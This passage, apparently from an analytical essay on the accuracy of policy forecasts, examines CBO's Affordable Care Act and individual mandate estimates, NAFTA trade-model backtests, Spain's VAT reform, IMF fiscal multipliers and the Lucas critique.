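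The TRIM2 experiment did not test the cancellation argument properly, because it forecast the change between two years, which mixes the effects of new rules with those of a growing economy. A direct test would have compared two policies in the same year, but only one of them can be in force. The panel could still have checked whether the 16 versions' estimates varied less for the difference between two policies than for either policy alone, but regretted that it lacked the resources. The team had also run the 1983 starting point only with the current method for monthly earnings and without ageing the data, so most versions subtracted a 1983 result produced in a different way. Some of the spread in the forecasts may come from that mismatch.

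### Forecasting the Affordable Care Act

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 was a much larger test, changing US health insurance in several ways at once. It extended Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and subsidised private insurance sold through new marketplaces. It also included the "individual mandate", which required most people to have insurance or pay a penalty. CBO forecast the effects with a microsimulation model, combined with models of taxes and state governments' decisions.

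In December 2017 CBO published a review of its record. In March 2010 it had forecast that 92% of people under 65 would have health insurance in 2016, and in May 2013 it lowered the forecast to 89%. The actual figure was 90%, up from 83% in 2013. The 2010 forecast was off by two percentage points, which looks impressive for a forecast of so large a change made six years ahead.

The forecasts of where people would get their insurance were much less accurate. Mondaq's *Latest CBO Estimates Show Insurance Coverage Growth Under the ACA* sets CBO's 2010 forecast beside its estimates from March 2016:

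| People under 65 in 2016, millions | 2010 forecast without the law | 2010 forecast with the law | 2016 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer insurance | 162 | 158 | 155 |
| Medicaid and children's programme | 35 | 51 | 68 |
| Marketplaces | none | 22 | 12 |
| Other insurance | 29 | 24 | 24 |
| Uninsured | 52 | 22 | 27 |

The figures in the last column add up to 286 million, but the population under 65 was 272 million, so the 2016 estimates must count some people under two kinds of insurance. The 2010 forecast did not, and this difference exaggerates the gap for Medicaid. The direction of the errors is still probably right. Glied, Arora and Solis-Roman (2015), in *The CBO's Crystal Ball*, found that CBO had overestimated marketplace enrolment by 30% and underestimated Medicaid enrolment by about 14%. These two errors partly offset each other in the total number of insured people.

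For 2014 and 2015 together, the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) 2010 forecast of spending on the Affordable Care Act's main subsidies was 14% too high, and its 2013 forecast was 14% too low. For 2016, the two forecasts were too high by 43% and 29%. The 2013 forecast, made with three more years of information, was therefore more accurate for 2016 but no more accurate for the earlier years. CBO was much more accurate than the federal Medicare and Medicaid actuaries, the RAND Corporation and the Lewin Group for 2014 and 2015, and about as accurate as their average for 2016.

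Some of the error came from a change in the law. The 2010 forecast assumed that every state would extend Medicaid, but in 2012 the Supreme Court made this optional, and some states declined. After adjusting for those states, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that was defending CBO against its critics, calculated that the fall in the uninsured rate was almost 90% of what CBO had predicted. A government relying on the forecast would have been just as wrong about the cost, even though it would be unfair to blame a model of household behaviour for failing to foresee a court ruling.

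CBO attributes more of the error in its subsidy forecasts to the economy and the behaviour of people and employers than to courts, later legislation and administrative decisions. *An Overview of CBO's Estimates of Federal Subsidies for Health Insurance* (Banthin, 2017) explains that CBO was still revising its forecasts after 2016 because people who qualified for marketplace subsidies were less interested in the plans than it had expected, and those who qualified for Medicaid were enrolling at a higher rate. Medicaid enrolment may have risen among eligible people because applying had become easier or carried less stigma, although fewer states extended the programme than the 2010 forecast assumed.

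To measure each cause separately, analysts would have to rerun the 2010 model with the actual economy and each state's actual decisions. The remaining error would come from behaviour and from the model itself. Kormendi and Meguire did something similar with TRIM2, applying the 1979 rules to 1985 households and the 1985 rules to 1979 households, which separated changes in welfare law from changes in the population.

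Even this would not establish the law's true effect. CBO's 2010 forecast implied that the law would reduce the number of uninsured people by 30 million, from 52 million to 22 million. If 52 million was the right baseline, the actual reduction was 25 million. If the economic recovery would have lowered the number to 47 million without the law, the reduction was 20 million, and the forecast effect was 50 percent too large. This problem is hard to avoid for some parts of the law. Many people who joined Medicaid were already eligible under the old rules, and CBO considers it impossible to tell from the records which of them would have enrolled without the law.

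### Removing the individual mandate

In 2017, when Congress was considering abolishing the individual mandate, CBO had to forecast what would happen to US health insurance with and without it. This seems to have been harder than forecasting the effects of the whole Affordable Care Act, although according to the cancellation argument it should have been easier, since most of the system would stay the same.

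CBO's *Repealing the Individual Health Insurance Mandate* (2017) estimated that repeal would leave 4 million more people uninsured in 2019 and 13 million more in 2027, and would save the government $338 billion over ten years. Congress removed the penalty from 2019 as part of that year's tax law. CBO's estimates of the effect kept shrinking:

| Date of estimate | Additional uninsured people |
|---|---|
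| December 2016 | 16 million in 2026 |
| November 2017 | 4 million in 2019, 12 million in 2021, 13 million in 2027 |
| May 2018 | 3 million in 2019, 8.5 million in 2027 |
| May 2019 | 7 million by 2021 |

The figures for 2018 come from HealthExec's *Individual mandate repeal won't be as bad for insurance coverage*, and those for 2019 come from The Fiscal Times' *Federal Subsidies for Insured People Under Age 65 Will Total $737 Billion* (2019). Later research suggests that the estimates Congress had in 2017 were too high.

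The weak point was CBO's assumption about behaviour. CBO could use research on prices to estimate how people would respond to a penalty that raised the cost of being uninsured. But it also assumed that the mandate had non-financial effects, because people tend to obey the law, the mandate had changed their attitudes to insurance, and they respond more strongly to penalties than to subsidies. In its calculations, these effects amplified the response to the price. Hong and Hopkins (2026), members of CBO's health modelling unit, review the later research in *The role of nonfinancial factors*. They classify the mandate's non-financial effect as "very small", meaning a change of less than one percentage point in the share of eligible people who enrol. Even if everyone under 65 were eligible, that would be fewer than 3 million people.

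The Medicaid forecast shows how much depended on this assumption. CBO expected that 5 million of the 13 million people would otherwise have been on Medicaid. Medicaid usually charges no premium, so most of them would have had little financial reason to go without it once the penalty was gone. CBO projected that this would reduce Medicaid spending by $179 billion over ten years, more than half the size of the total saving. The federal Medicare and Medicaid actuaries assumed that repeal would not affect Medicaid enrolment. They expected about 2.5 million fewer people to have private insurance in 2019 and a smaller effect after that, according to a footnote reproduced in the National Taxpayers Union's *New Report Reveals How Wrong CBO Was About the Individual Mandate*. The Union is an advocacy group and a critic of CBO, but the actuaries do seem to have been closer on this question.

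In its November 2017 report, CBO acknowledged that the evidence was limited, that other organisations had published smaller estimates, and that its own revised methods would probably give smaller effects too. Yet it gave a single figure for each outcome, with no range, a practice Arrow had complained about 37 years earlier. The projected saving of $338 billion then helped to offset the projected cost of the tax cuts. A range based on the actuaries' assumptions at one end and CBO's at the other would have shown Congress that much of the saving depended on a disputed guess about why people enrol in Medicaid.

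CBO's *Federal subsidies for health insurance coverage for people under age 65* (2018) put the number of uninsured people at 29 million for 2018, and the 2019 edition put it at 30 million for 2019, the first year without the mandate penalty. That increase of 1 million does not by itself disprove the forecast of 4 million, because the 2019 projections still included a large effect from the repeal, partly offset by other changes that increased coverage. A forecaster can defend almost any estimated policy effect by changing the baseline, as in the dispute over the 2009 stimulus, so only separate research on the mandate could show whether CBO's estimate was right.

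Over the same period, CBO forecast levels well. Its September 2017 projections of health spending in 2018 were generally close to the actual amounts, and the largest error was a 5% overestimate for Medicaid. The panel's rule that forecasts of differences are more reliable than forecasts of levels therefore seems to have been backwards in this case. Levels are easy to predict because most people keep the same insurance from one year to the next, whereas the effect of the mandate depended entirely on the few who would change their decision about coverage.

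CBO introduced a new model, HISIM2, in 2019, but the usual checks can't show whether it would handle a similar question better. Minicozzi and Kim (2019) report that the model reproduces the share of people with each type of insurance in 2015 almost exactly, because CBO chose the values representing people's unexplained preferences to make it match. Their comparison with 2016 tax records is more informative. HISIM2 put 55% of Medicaid enrollees below the poverty line, compared with the US Treasury's 53%, and the gap was no larger in any other income group. But the penalty for being uninsured was in force in both years, so neither check can distinguish people who had insurance because of it from those who would have had it anyway.

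The outcome of another CBO forecast of this kind is not yet known. From January 2027, states must check every six months, instead of every twelve, whether people who joined Medicaid through the Affordable Care Act's expansion still qualify. The rule doesn't change what anyone pays. Hong and Hopkins report CBO's estimate that about 10% of these enrollees will lose coverage after the first six-month check, 70% of them for procedural reasons such as missed paperwork. CBO based this estimate on the results of yearly checks. Because the rule covers only the expansion group, evaluators can compare that group with other Medicaid enrollees, although the two groups differ in income and health.

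## Equilibrium forecasts compared with later outcomes

CBO's forecast for the individual mandate depended on how a few people would respond to a penalty. A tariff cut sets off many more responses, changing what importers pay, then what domestic producers can charge, and eventually wages in industries that don't trade internationally. Governments usually forecast these effects with equilibrium models, and economists have compared some of the forecasts with later outcomes. The models often failed to identify which industries would grow, although governments particularly wanted this information.

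### From a tariff cut to a forecast

A trade model starts from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other industry. *Quantitative Trade Models* (Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach, 2016) describes how modellers build on these tables. Many use the database of the Global Trade Analysis Project (GTAP), a research network. The database's ninth version covers 57 industries in 140 regions.

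Countries often import and export the same kind of good, which would make little sense if all cars were identical and buyers simply chose the cheapest. Most models therefore distinguish goods by country of origin, so that a German car and a Japanese car are different products. An elasticity, $\sigma$, governs how readily buyers switch between them when prices change. For an imported and a domestic version of one good, the quantities that buyers choose satisfy

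$$\frac{q_M}{q_H} = \left(\frac{a_M}{a_H}\cdot\frac{p_H}{p_M}\right)^{\sigma}$$

where $M$ is the imported version and $H$ the domestic one, the $p$s are prices including any tariff, and the $a$s represent buyers' taste for each version.

The modeller calibrates the model by choosing the $a$s so that it reproduces the base year's purchases. Kehoe (1996), in *Social Accounting Matrices and Applied General Equilibrium Models*, describes the idea as constructing "artificial people" who make the same transactions as their real counterparts. This guarantees an exact fit, but one year's purchases can't also determine $\sigma$.

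Suppose that a country buys one imported car for every nine domestic ones, that both cost the same before tax, and that imports carry a 10% tariff. A taste ratio $a_M/a_H$ of 0.53 reproduces these purchases exactly if $\sigma$ is 3, and so does a ratio of 0.84 if $\sigma$ is 8. To forecast the effect of free trade, the modeller sets the tariff to zero and solves the model again. Imports relative to domestic sales then grow by a factor of $1.1^{\sigma}$, an increase of 33% in the first version and 114% in the second. Both versions fit the base year perfectly, but the second forecasts more than three times as much growth. A full model would also let wages and producers' prices adjust, but its forecast would still depend on $\sigma$.

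### The forecasts for North America

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect in 1994 and removed nearly all tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Most analyses of the agreement before it took effect used equilibrium models. *Improving the Analysis of Trade Policy* (Kehoe, Pujolàs and Rossbach, 2018) reports that 10 of the 12 studies at a 1992 conference organised by the US International Trade Commission used them.

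Kehoe (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models*, checked three of the best-known NAFTA models and found that they "drastically underestimated" the agreement's effect on trade. Drusilla Brown, Alan Deardorff and Robert Stern built a model of Canada, Mexico and the United States. David Cox and Richard Harris modelled Canada, and Horacio Sobarzo modelled Mexico, in work to which Kehoe contributed.

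Kehoe, Rossbach and Ruhl (2013), in *Using the New Products Margin to Predict the Industry-Level Impact of Trade*, extended the comparison to 2009. For each industry, they measured the growth of exports since 1989 relative to the growth of the exporting country's GDP, so that growth in the whole economy would not by itself look like growth in trade. They calculated the correlation between forecast and actual growth across industries, giving more weight to industries with more trade. A correlation of 1 means the forecasts matched the pattern of growth perfectly, and 0 means they had no linear relation to it.

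A forecast can have a perfect correlation and still be useless for planning, for example if it puts growth at a tenth of the true figure in every industry. The researchers therefore also fitted the line

$$\text{actual growth} = a + b \times \text{forecast growth}$$

for which a perfect forecast gives $a = 0$ and $b = 1$.

Across the six trade flows among the three countries, the correlations for the Brown-Deardorff-Stern model ranged from −0.28 for Canadian exports to the United States to 0.39 for US exports to Canada, and the trade-weighted average was zero. The correlations for the Cox-Harris model were 0.06 for Canada's total exports and 0.04 for its imports. The Cox-Harris model forecast that textiles and leather would be Canada's fastest-growing exports, rising 109% relative to GDP, but they rose 18%. It also forecast a 7% fall in mining exports, which rose 117%.

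The changes forecast by Sobarzo's model had a correlation of −0.12 with the actual changes in Mexico's imports from its two partners, but a respectable 0.43 for its exports to them. Even for exports, the forecast changes were far too small. The model forecast a 5% fall in exports of transport equipment relative to GDP, but they rose by 126%.

### Products that countries barely traded

The Brown-Deardorff-Stern model forecast that Canadian chemical exports to the United States would fall by 3.1% relative to Canada's GDP, but they rose by 99.6%. Most of this growth came from products with small initial sales. Kehoe and colleagues divided the industry into 318 products. In 1989, 62% of its exports came from 22 products that Canada already sold in quantity, and these exports grew by 47%. Exports of the other 296 products grew by 187%. Growth within this second group was very uneven, with exports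 of sulphonamides growing by more than 3,400% while those of chlorine fell.

The researchers turned this pattern into a forecasting rule with a single variable:

1. Sort about 1,800 products by how much one country exported to the other in the first three years of data.
2. Starting with the smallest, add products until they account for 10% of trade in the base year. These are the "least-traded products".
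3. Calculate the share of each industry's exports that comes from them, $s_j$.
4. Forecast that industry $j$ will grow by $\alpha + \beta s_j$, where $\beta$ is positive.

An analyst needs values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to get a forecast in per cent. The correlation doesn't depend on them, because every positive $\beta$ puts the industries in the same order with the same relative gaps. The rule did better than the Brown-Deardorff-Stern model on all six flows, and its correlation averaged 0.39.

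The equilibrium models could not have produced this pattern. In the formula above, removing a 10% tariff multiplies imports by $1.1^{\sigma}$, whatever their initial volume. If the country was importing nothing, calibration sets $a_M$ to zero, and imports stay at zero after any tariff cut. In these models, low trade reflects a weak preference for imports, but the actual obstacle may be the tariff or the cost of finding customers abroad.

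Costas Arkolakis has proposed that the cost of finding customers makes small export lines grow faster than large ones when a tariff falls. An exporter must pay to reach foreign buyers, and each additional group costs more to reach than the last. A firm with few foreign customers can therefore find more of them cheaply, but a firm that already reaches most of the market can't.

Kehoe (2014) acknowledges in *The Challenge of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reform* that the rule has no theory behind it. The rule also can't forecast wages, prices or welfare. It ranks industries without using the tariffs, so it would give the same ranking for an agreement that covered only cars. Exports of little-traded products also surge when an economy is growing fast, so some of the growth that the rule predicts would probably have happened without an agreement and belongs in the baseline. Still, the rule shows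 that the models missed something an analyst could have predicted from data available before NAFTA.

The rule's results also depend on how the analyst sorts the products. For Mexico's exports, comparing the rule with Sobarzo's model required combining the United States and Canada into one partner. The rule's correlation was then 0.04, while the model's was 0.43.

### The same test on a current model

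The NAFTA models were old, so Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach repeated the exercise with GTAP's standard model, which governments still use to assess trade agreements. For each of four agreements that took effect between 2004 and 2008, they calibrated the model to 2004, combined all countries except the two partners into a single region, and set the tariffs between the partners to zero. They compared the forecasts with actual growth from 2002 to 2015 in up to 42 industries, again relative to the exporter's GDP.

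| Exporter and importer | Average tariff in 2002 | Correlation, GTAP | Correlation, least-traded rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States to Australia | 4.5% | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Australia to United States | 3.9% | −0.14 | 0.53 |
| United States to Chile | 7.0% | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Chile to United States | 2.8% | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| China to Chile | 7.0% | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Chile to China | 11.7% | 0.04 | 0.07 |
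| China to New Zealand | 4.1% | −0.36 | 0.61 |
| New Zealand to China | 11.7% | −0.09 | 0.48 |
| Average | 6.6% | 0.00 | 0.49 |

The rule scored higher than the GTAP forecast on every trade flow, though only barely for Chile's exports to China. The gap was widest for China's exports to New Zealand, where the least-traded products grew from 10% to 30% of trade. A New Zealand minister deciding which industries needed help with Chinese competition would have done better with no forecast than with the GTAP one.

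### Could a good model have scored this badly?

These comparisons check a policy's forecast effect against the total change in trade, which also reflects everything else that happened over 13 or 20 years. Even a perfect model of tariffs could therefore score badly. If tariff cuts account for 4% of the variation in growth across industries, and the other causes are unrelated to them, a perfect forecast of the tariffs' effects would have a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$ with actual growth. The tariffs in the table were mostly low, so removing them may well have had only a minor influence. A better test would isolate the changes that tariffs caused, as economists have since done for a model of the US–China trade war.

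The researchers removed two of the most obvious disturbances. They excluded petroleum, which rose from 1.9% to 33.6% of US exports to Chile because of fracking, and Australian beef exports to the United States, where a quota remained in place and mad cow disease had helped to raise prices. Both decisions seem reasonable, but the researchers made them after seeing the data, and similar but less obvious events must have affected other industries.

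Some later models have predicted NAFTA's effects far better. Shikher's *Predicting the Effects of NAFTA* describes one in which producers within an industry differ in productivity and buyers get each product from the cheapest source, including transport costs and tariffs. In this model, low trade in a product results from high costs, which a trade agreement can reduce. Shikher compared predicted and actual changes in import shares, such as Mexico's share of US textile imports. Across eight manufacturing industries, the correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the Brown-Deardorff-Stern model.

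In *Predicting the effects of NAFTA with the BDS, GTAP, and EK models*, Fox, Shikher and Tsigas (2015) ran the GTAP model on data from before NAFTA and obtained a correlation of 0.86. The next table shows the forecasts for each country's total trade.

| Change relative to GDP, 1989–2008 | Actual | Brown-Deardorff-Stern | GTAP, run later | Shikher's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian exports | 66.7% | 4.3% | 23.6% | 45.4% |
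| Canadian imports | 58.2% | 4.2% | 16.9% | 37.1% |
| Mexican exports | 120.3% | 50.8% | 79.4% | 130.4% |
| Mexican imports | 64.2% | 34.0% | 42.2% | 58.3% |
| US exports | 39.2% | 2.9% | 11.0% | 24.0% |
| US imports | 46.2% | 2.3% | 7.7% | 17.5% |

Actual increases in trade were about 2 to 20 times those in the Brown-Deardorff-Stern forecast. Some of that growth had nothing to do with NAFTA, so the model's true error was probably smaller. But Shikher's model, using the same starting year, came much closer to the actual increases.

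GTAP's model scored 0.86 on NAFTA and zero on the four later agreements, probably in part because NAFTA removed larger barriers. Mexico's tariffs and other restrictions together added about 31% to the price of imported manufactures. The NAFTA test was also easier to score well on, because it used eight broad industries, which average out many events that affect single products. It also compared import shares, which don't change when a country increases its purchases from all suppliers in the same proportion, so part of the baseline drops out of the comparison. Textiles had some of the highest barriers, but they don't explain the good result by themselves, since GTAP's forecasts for Mexico's share of US imports still have a correlation of about 0.9 with the actual changes in the other seven industries. GTAP therefore seems useful for forecasting how a large cut in barriers will affect broad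 industries, and much less useful for small cuts and narrow industries.

The later models also had the advantage of data that did not exist in 1992. Fox and colleagues took their estimates of non-tariff barriers, such as quotas, from 1999–2001, when NAFTA was already in force. They argue that this probably made their growth forecasts too low, since some barriers had already fallen, and that the pattern across industries is less likely to have changed. But when Shikher gave the newer model the elasticity, tariffs and non-tariff barriers from the Brown-Deardorff-Stern model, its correlation fell from 0.95 to 0.74, mostly because of the figures for non-tariff barriers. The Brown-Deardorff-Stern model itself had a correlation of 0.44 on the same flows.

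Shikher also tested the elasticity separately. The newer model used 8.28, while the older one used about 3. Lowering it to 3 in the newer model cut the average forecast change in import shares from 43% to 10%, compared with an actual average of 36%. The correlation fell only to 0.87. This suggests that the amount of trade growth the model forecasts depends mostly on the elasticity, while the barriers determine where that growth occurs.

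All these high scores exclude trade between Canada and Mexico, which every model forecast badly. This was only about 1% of NAFTA trade, so a finance ministry could reasonably ignore it, but it started from almost nothing, and the missing mechanism should matter most there.

Including trade between Canada and Mexico can change which forecasting method scores better. Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach tested another recent model of NAFTA, by Lorenzo Caliendo and Fernando Parro, and reported an average correlation of −0.01, against 0.33 for the least-traded rule. That average gives the two tiny Canada–Mexico flows as much weight as the other four. Without them, the model averages 0.27 and the rule 0.24. The model also did about equally well when the researchers removed the links between industries, which are a main reason for using such a detailed model.

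All of these later tests used outcomes that were already known. The US–Korea agreement allows a cleaner test, because Kehoe, Rossbach and Ruhl published the rule's forecasts in 2013, a year after the agreement took effect, alongside those of an equilibrium model built by Shikher and Onur Yaylaci. The two sets of forecasts differ sharply. For US food exports to Korea, the model forecast growth of 422% and the rule forecast 27%. Researchers could now compare both with more than a decade of trade data to see which was closer.

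The models' builders also did not report NAFTA's effect on trade as their main result. Kehoe and Kehoe's *Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models* summarises forecasts by four teams, which put the gain in economic welfare at 2% to 5% of GDP for Mexico, about 0.1% for the United States and nothing for Canada. According to Fox and colleagues, later studies generally agree that the effects on welfare, prices and employment were fairly small. This partly supports the models, though those studies also had to estimate what would have happened without NAFTA. Agreement on these overall effects also doesn't help a government that wants to know which workers will need retraining.

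Newer models can also mispredict productivity. According to a summary by the Nottingham School of Economics, Holger Breinlich and Alejandro Cuñat tested models with many different firms on the 1989 trade agreement between Canada and the United States. Most of these models predicted productivity gains that were about ten times too small relative to the trade growth they predicted. Breinlich and Cuñat closed the gap by letting individual firms become more productive, but they made this change after the gains were known, so it would have to be tested on another agreement.

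### Spain's tax reform

The best record for an equilibrium model comes from a policy that was mainly about tax. When Spain joined the European Community in 1986, it replaced a complicated set of sales taxes with value-added tax. In *An Evaluation of the Performance of an Applied General Equilibrium Model*, Kehoe, Polo and Sancho (1995) compared the outcome with forecasts from a model they had helped to build beforehand, and judged that the model had performed well.

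They ran the model in three ways: with the policy alone, with only the outside events of 1986, and with both. The main outside events were a drought, which reduced farm output, and a fall in the price of oil. Kehoe's 2014 presentation gives the correlations with what happened:

| Model run | Nine categories of consumer prices | Five items of public finance |
|---|---|---|
| Policy only | −0.08 | 0.99 |
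| Outside events only | 0.87 | −0.70 |
| Both | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The figure of 0.94 for prices is weak evidence that the model handled the tax change correctly. With the drought and the oil price included but no reform, the model still scores 0.87, so those outside events account for most of the match. Adding them afterwards is a fair way to test a conditional forecast, but nobody could have known about them when the government was deciding. The forecast that was possible then, based on the policy alone, had no relation to later prices. It predicted that food prices would fall by 2.3%, but they rose by 1.8%.

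The result for public finances is much stronger, because it came from the policy alone. The model forecast that revenue from indirect taxes, net of subsidies, would rise by 3.3% of GDP, and it rose by 2.4%. The model also forecast that tariff revenue would fall by 0.8% of GDP, and it fell by 0.6%. With only five items, one large change can dominate a correlation, but the model got the direction of four of them right, and the fifth was close to zero.

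### Budget cuts in Europe

Forecasts of how budget cuts affect growth depend on the fiscal multiplier, the change in national output caused by a one-unit change in government spending or taxes. If the multiplier is 0.5, cuts worth 1% of GDP reduce output by 0.5%. Many European governments began cutting their deficits in 2010, and growth in several of these countries fell well short of International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts. In *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, Blanchard and Leigh (2013), two economists at the fund, examined whether IMF forecasters had assumed too small a multiplier.

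The IMF's country teams combine models with judgement and don't publish a multiplier for each forecast, so Blanchard and Leigh had to infer the mistake from the errors. Let $F$ be a country's planned budget cuts as a percentage of GDP, $m$ the true multiplier and $\hat{m}$ the one implicit in the forecast. With $b$ and $\hat{b}$ again standing for the true and forecast baselines, the error in forecast growth is

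$$\text{actual} - \text{forecast} = (b - \hat{b}) - (m - \hat{m})F$$

For a single country, this has the same problem as the unemployment example at the start, because one error has two possible causes. With many countries, a researcher can check whether the errors were larger where governments planned deeper cuts. If the baseline errors are unrelated to $F$, the slope of the line through the points estimates $-(m - \hat{m})$.

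Blanchard and Leigh compared planned budget cuts in 26 European economies with the errors in the IMF's early-2010 growth forecasts for 2010 and 2011. For each additional 1% of GDP in planned cuts, growth was on average about 1.1 percentage points lower than forecast. Forecasters seem to have assumed a multiplier of about 0.5, which would make the true one about 1.6. At that multiplier, cuts worth 3% of GDP would reduce output by 4.8% rather than 1.5%.

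Two conditions in 2010 could plausibly explain such a large multiplier. Central banks normally soften the effect of budget cuts by lowering interest rates, but rates were already close to zero. Many households and firms also couldn't borrow to make up for lost income. A multiplier estimated from ordinary years would reflect the central bank's help, so it would be too low for 2010.

The main objection concerns the condition about the baseline. Governments such as Greece's planned the deepest cuts because lenders had lost confidence in them, which would have reduced growth even without the cuts. If forecasters underestimated the crisis, the baseline errors were worst where $F$ was largest, and the slope includes damage that the crisis, not the cuts, caused. CPB, the Dutch government's economic forecasting bureau, reports that the OECD made both parts of this argument, suggesting that the result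 depended on including Greece and that forecasters' wrong assumption that the euro crisis would ease was the more important source of error.

Blanchard and Leigh added other conditions that forecasters could have known about in 2010, such as public debt and trouble in the banks, and the slope changed little. This partly addresses the objection, but it can't rule out a later loss of confidence. The multiplier was probably well above 0.5, as other research on deep recessions also suggests, but the estimate of 1.6 is much less certain.

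The relation weakened in later years. Blanchard and Leigh suggest that forecasters may have learned from their mistake and that multipliers may also have fallen. Their method can't separate these explanations, because the slope measures only the gap between the true multiplier and the assumed one. The slope would shrink to zero whether forecasters had raised their estimate to 1.6 or the true multiplier had fallen to 0.5.

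### What the base year leaves out

The Spanish revenue forecast succeeded because the base-year data already contained most of the necessary information. Revenue from a new sales tax depends mainly on what people buy, which the input-output tables recorded. NAFTA's effects depended partly on firms that had hardly begun to export, and the effects of Europe's budget cuts depended on what happens when interest rates can't fall. Fitting a model to data from an ordinary year, however carefully, would not have added either mechanism to it.

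A good fit to the base year is weak evidence for a forecast until someone has identified the number that determines the policy's effect and checked its source. The Kenyan model that RIAPA-AI operates, for instance, reproduces the economy of 2019, but that doesn't show whether it can predict how far food prices would rise after a 20% fall in cereal productivity. The rise depends on how easily households switch to other foods and traders bring in imports. Data from an earlier failed harvest would be much better evidence. Even then, the elasticities that measure these responses might not hold under a new policy, an objection that economists call the Lucas critique.

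## When people respond to the policy or to the forecast

Behavioural feedback takes three forms. People respond to a policy itself, for example by reporting less income when the tax on it rises. They also respond to the rule they think the government follows, which is the form the Lucas critique concerns. A firm that expects a tax credit next year, for example, may postpone its investment. Finally, people respond to published forecasts, as when drivers stay at home because of a warning about traffic jams. A model can account for one of these responses well and still miss the other two.

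### A tax rise with and without a response

Suppose a government collects 100 from a 20% tax on a base of 500, and plans to raise the rate to 30%. If the base stays the same, the tax will raise 150. But taxpayers who used to keep 80% of each taxed euro will now keep 70%, and some of them will work less or move income out of reach of the tax. A common assumption is that the base changes with the share people keep, at a constant elasticity $e$. Revenue at a tax rate $t$ is then

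$$t \times 500 \times \left(\frac{1-t}{0.8}\right)^{e}$$

| Tax rate | Revenue if the base doesn't respond | Revenue if $e = 0.5$ | Revenue if $e = 1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 21% | 105 | 104.3 | 103.7 |
| 30% | 150 | 140.3 | 131.3 |
| 60% | 300 | 212.1 | 150.0 |

The policy effect is the extra revenue. For the 30% rate, it is 50 if nobody responds, about 40 with an elasticity of 0.5, and about 31 with an elasticity of 1. In the last case, a forecast that assumes nobody responds overstates the gain by 60%.

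Brookings' *Can AI model economic choices?* argues that tax models are relatively accurate for changes close to current policy, because small changes cause small responses. This is true of total revenue, since at a rate of 21% the forecast that leaves out behaviour is at most about 1% too high. It is much less true of the policy's effect on revenue, because if the elasticity is 1, the forecast gain of 5 is still more than a third too high.

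The forecast therefore depends on the elasticity, which can't be estimated from the model's own data because tax returns don't show what people would have earned under other rates. According to Brookings, the Urban-Brookings Tax Policy Center's model uses estimates from other research, in which people report slightly less income as their marginal rate rises and high earners respond more.

Those estimates come from past reforms, when taxpayers may have had different opportunities. Suppose researchers measured an elasticity of 0.5 when few people could reclassify their wages as company profits. If reclassifying wages has since become easy, the true elasticity might be 1, and the government would then collect 31 instead of the 40 it expected. A backtest on the old reform would not reveal the problem, because 0.5 was correct at the time.

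### When people learn the government's rule

Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made a more general objection. The large economic models of the time consisted of equations that economists had estimated from past data. In simplified form,

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ the policy, $\varepsilon$ random shocks, and $\theta$ a set of estimated numbers, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To simulate a new policy, analysts changed $x$ and left $\theta$ alone. But $\theta$ summarises decisions that people made while expecting a certain pattern of policy. If the government changes the pattern, people will make different decisions, and $\theta$ will change too.

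Lucas's main target was the belief that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. The models implied this because unemployment had usually been lower when inflation was higher. In the alternative that Lucas describes, a firm sees the price of its own product before it learns what has happened to prices in general. When all prices rise faster than expected, each firm partly mistakes the rise for stronger demand for its own product, and produces more:

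$$\text{output above normal} = b \times (\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation})$$

If $b = 0.5$ and inflation has averaged 2% for years, output will be 1% above normal whenever inflation happens to reach 4%, and a statistician will find a reliable relationship between the two. If the government then holds inflation at 4%, firms will come to expect 4%, and output will return to normal. More data from the years of 2% inflation would make the statistician's estimate more precise but no more useful for this decision.

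A second example, a tax credit for business investment, shows how large the error could be. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such tax changes as if firms expected each one to be permanent. Lucas instead supposed that firms know the probability $q$ that a credit will appear next year if there is none now, and the probability $p$ that an existing credit will continue. When the credit is switched on, the capital that firms want rises in proportion to

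$$1 + r + (q - p)(1 - \delta)$$

where $r$ is the cost of capital and $\delta$ the rate at which equipment wears out. With Hall and Jorgenson's figures of 14% and 15%, the results are:

| What firms expect of the credit | $p$ | $q$ | Value of the formula | Compared with a permanent credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely introduced, but then permanent | 1 | 0 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Lasts one year, returns after five on average | 0 | 0.2 | 1.31 | 4.5 times |
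| In force every other year | 0 | 1 | 1.99 | 6.9 times |

A temporary credit has a stronger immediate effect because firms hurry to buy equipment while it lasts, and may have been waiting for it. The credit is equally generous in all three rows, and only the firms' expectations differ. The figures come from a simple model, not from measurements. Lucas assumed that firms adjust their capital fully within a year, and acknowledged that a more realistic delay would probably lower the ratio of 4.5 somewhat.

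Lucas accepted that the big models were good at short-term forecasting, but denied that this was evidence about the accuracy of their policy simulations. Forecasters frequently re-estimated their equations and shifted them up or down to correct for recent errors, so they could keep up with changes in behaviour they had not predicted. That is good enough for forecasting the next quarter, but a policy simulation has to predict the change in behaviour before it happens.

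The critique still allows some policy forecasts. Hall and Jorgenson's method gives the right answer if firms believe the credit is permanent. When a government announces a rule that people understand, an analyst can work out how their decisions should change. Lucas thought that no conceivable model could predict how people would respond to improvised, unannounced measures. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

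Many Keynesian economists doubted that the critique explained much of what went wrong in the 1970s, when unemployment and inflation rose together. A common reply to the critique is that some relationships are stable enough in practice. This is reasonable, because Lucas showed that $\theta$ can change but not by how much, and he expected people to adapt slowly in most cases. Few shoppers revise their view of how the government behaves because of a modest change in sales tax. The model that forecast revenue from Spain's value-added tax relied on spending patterns from before the reform, and its forecast was fairly close.

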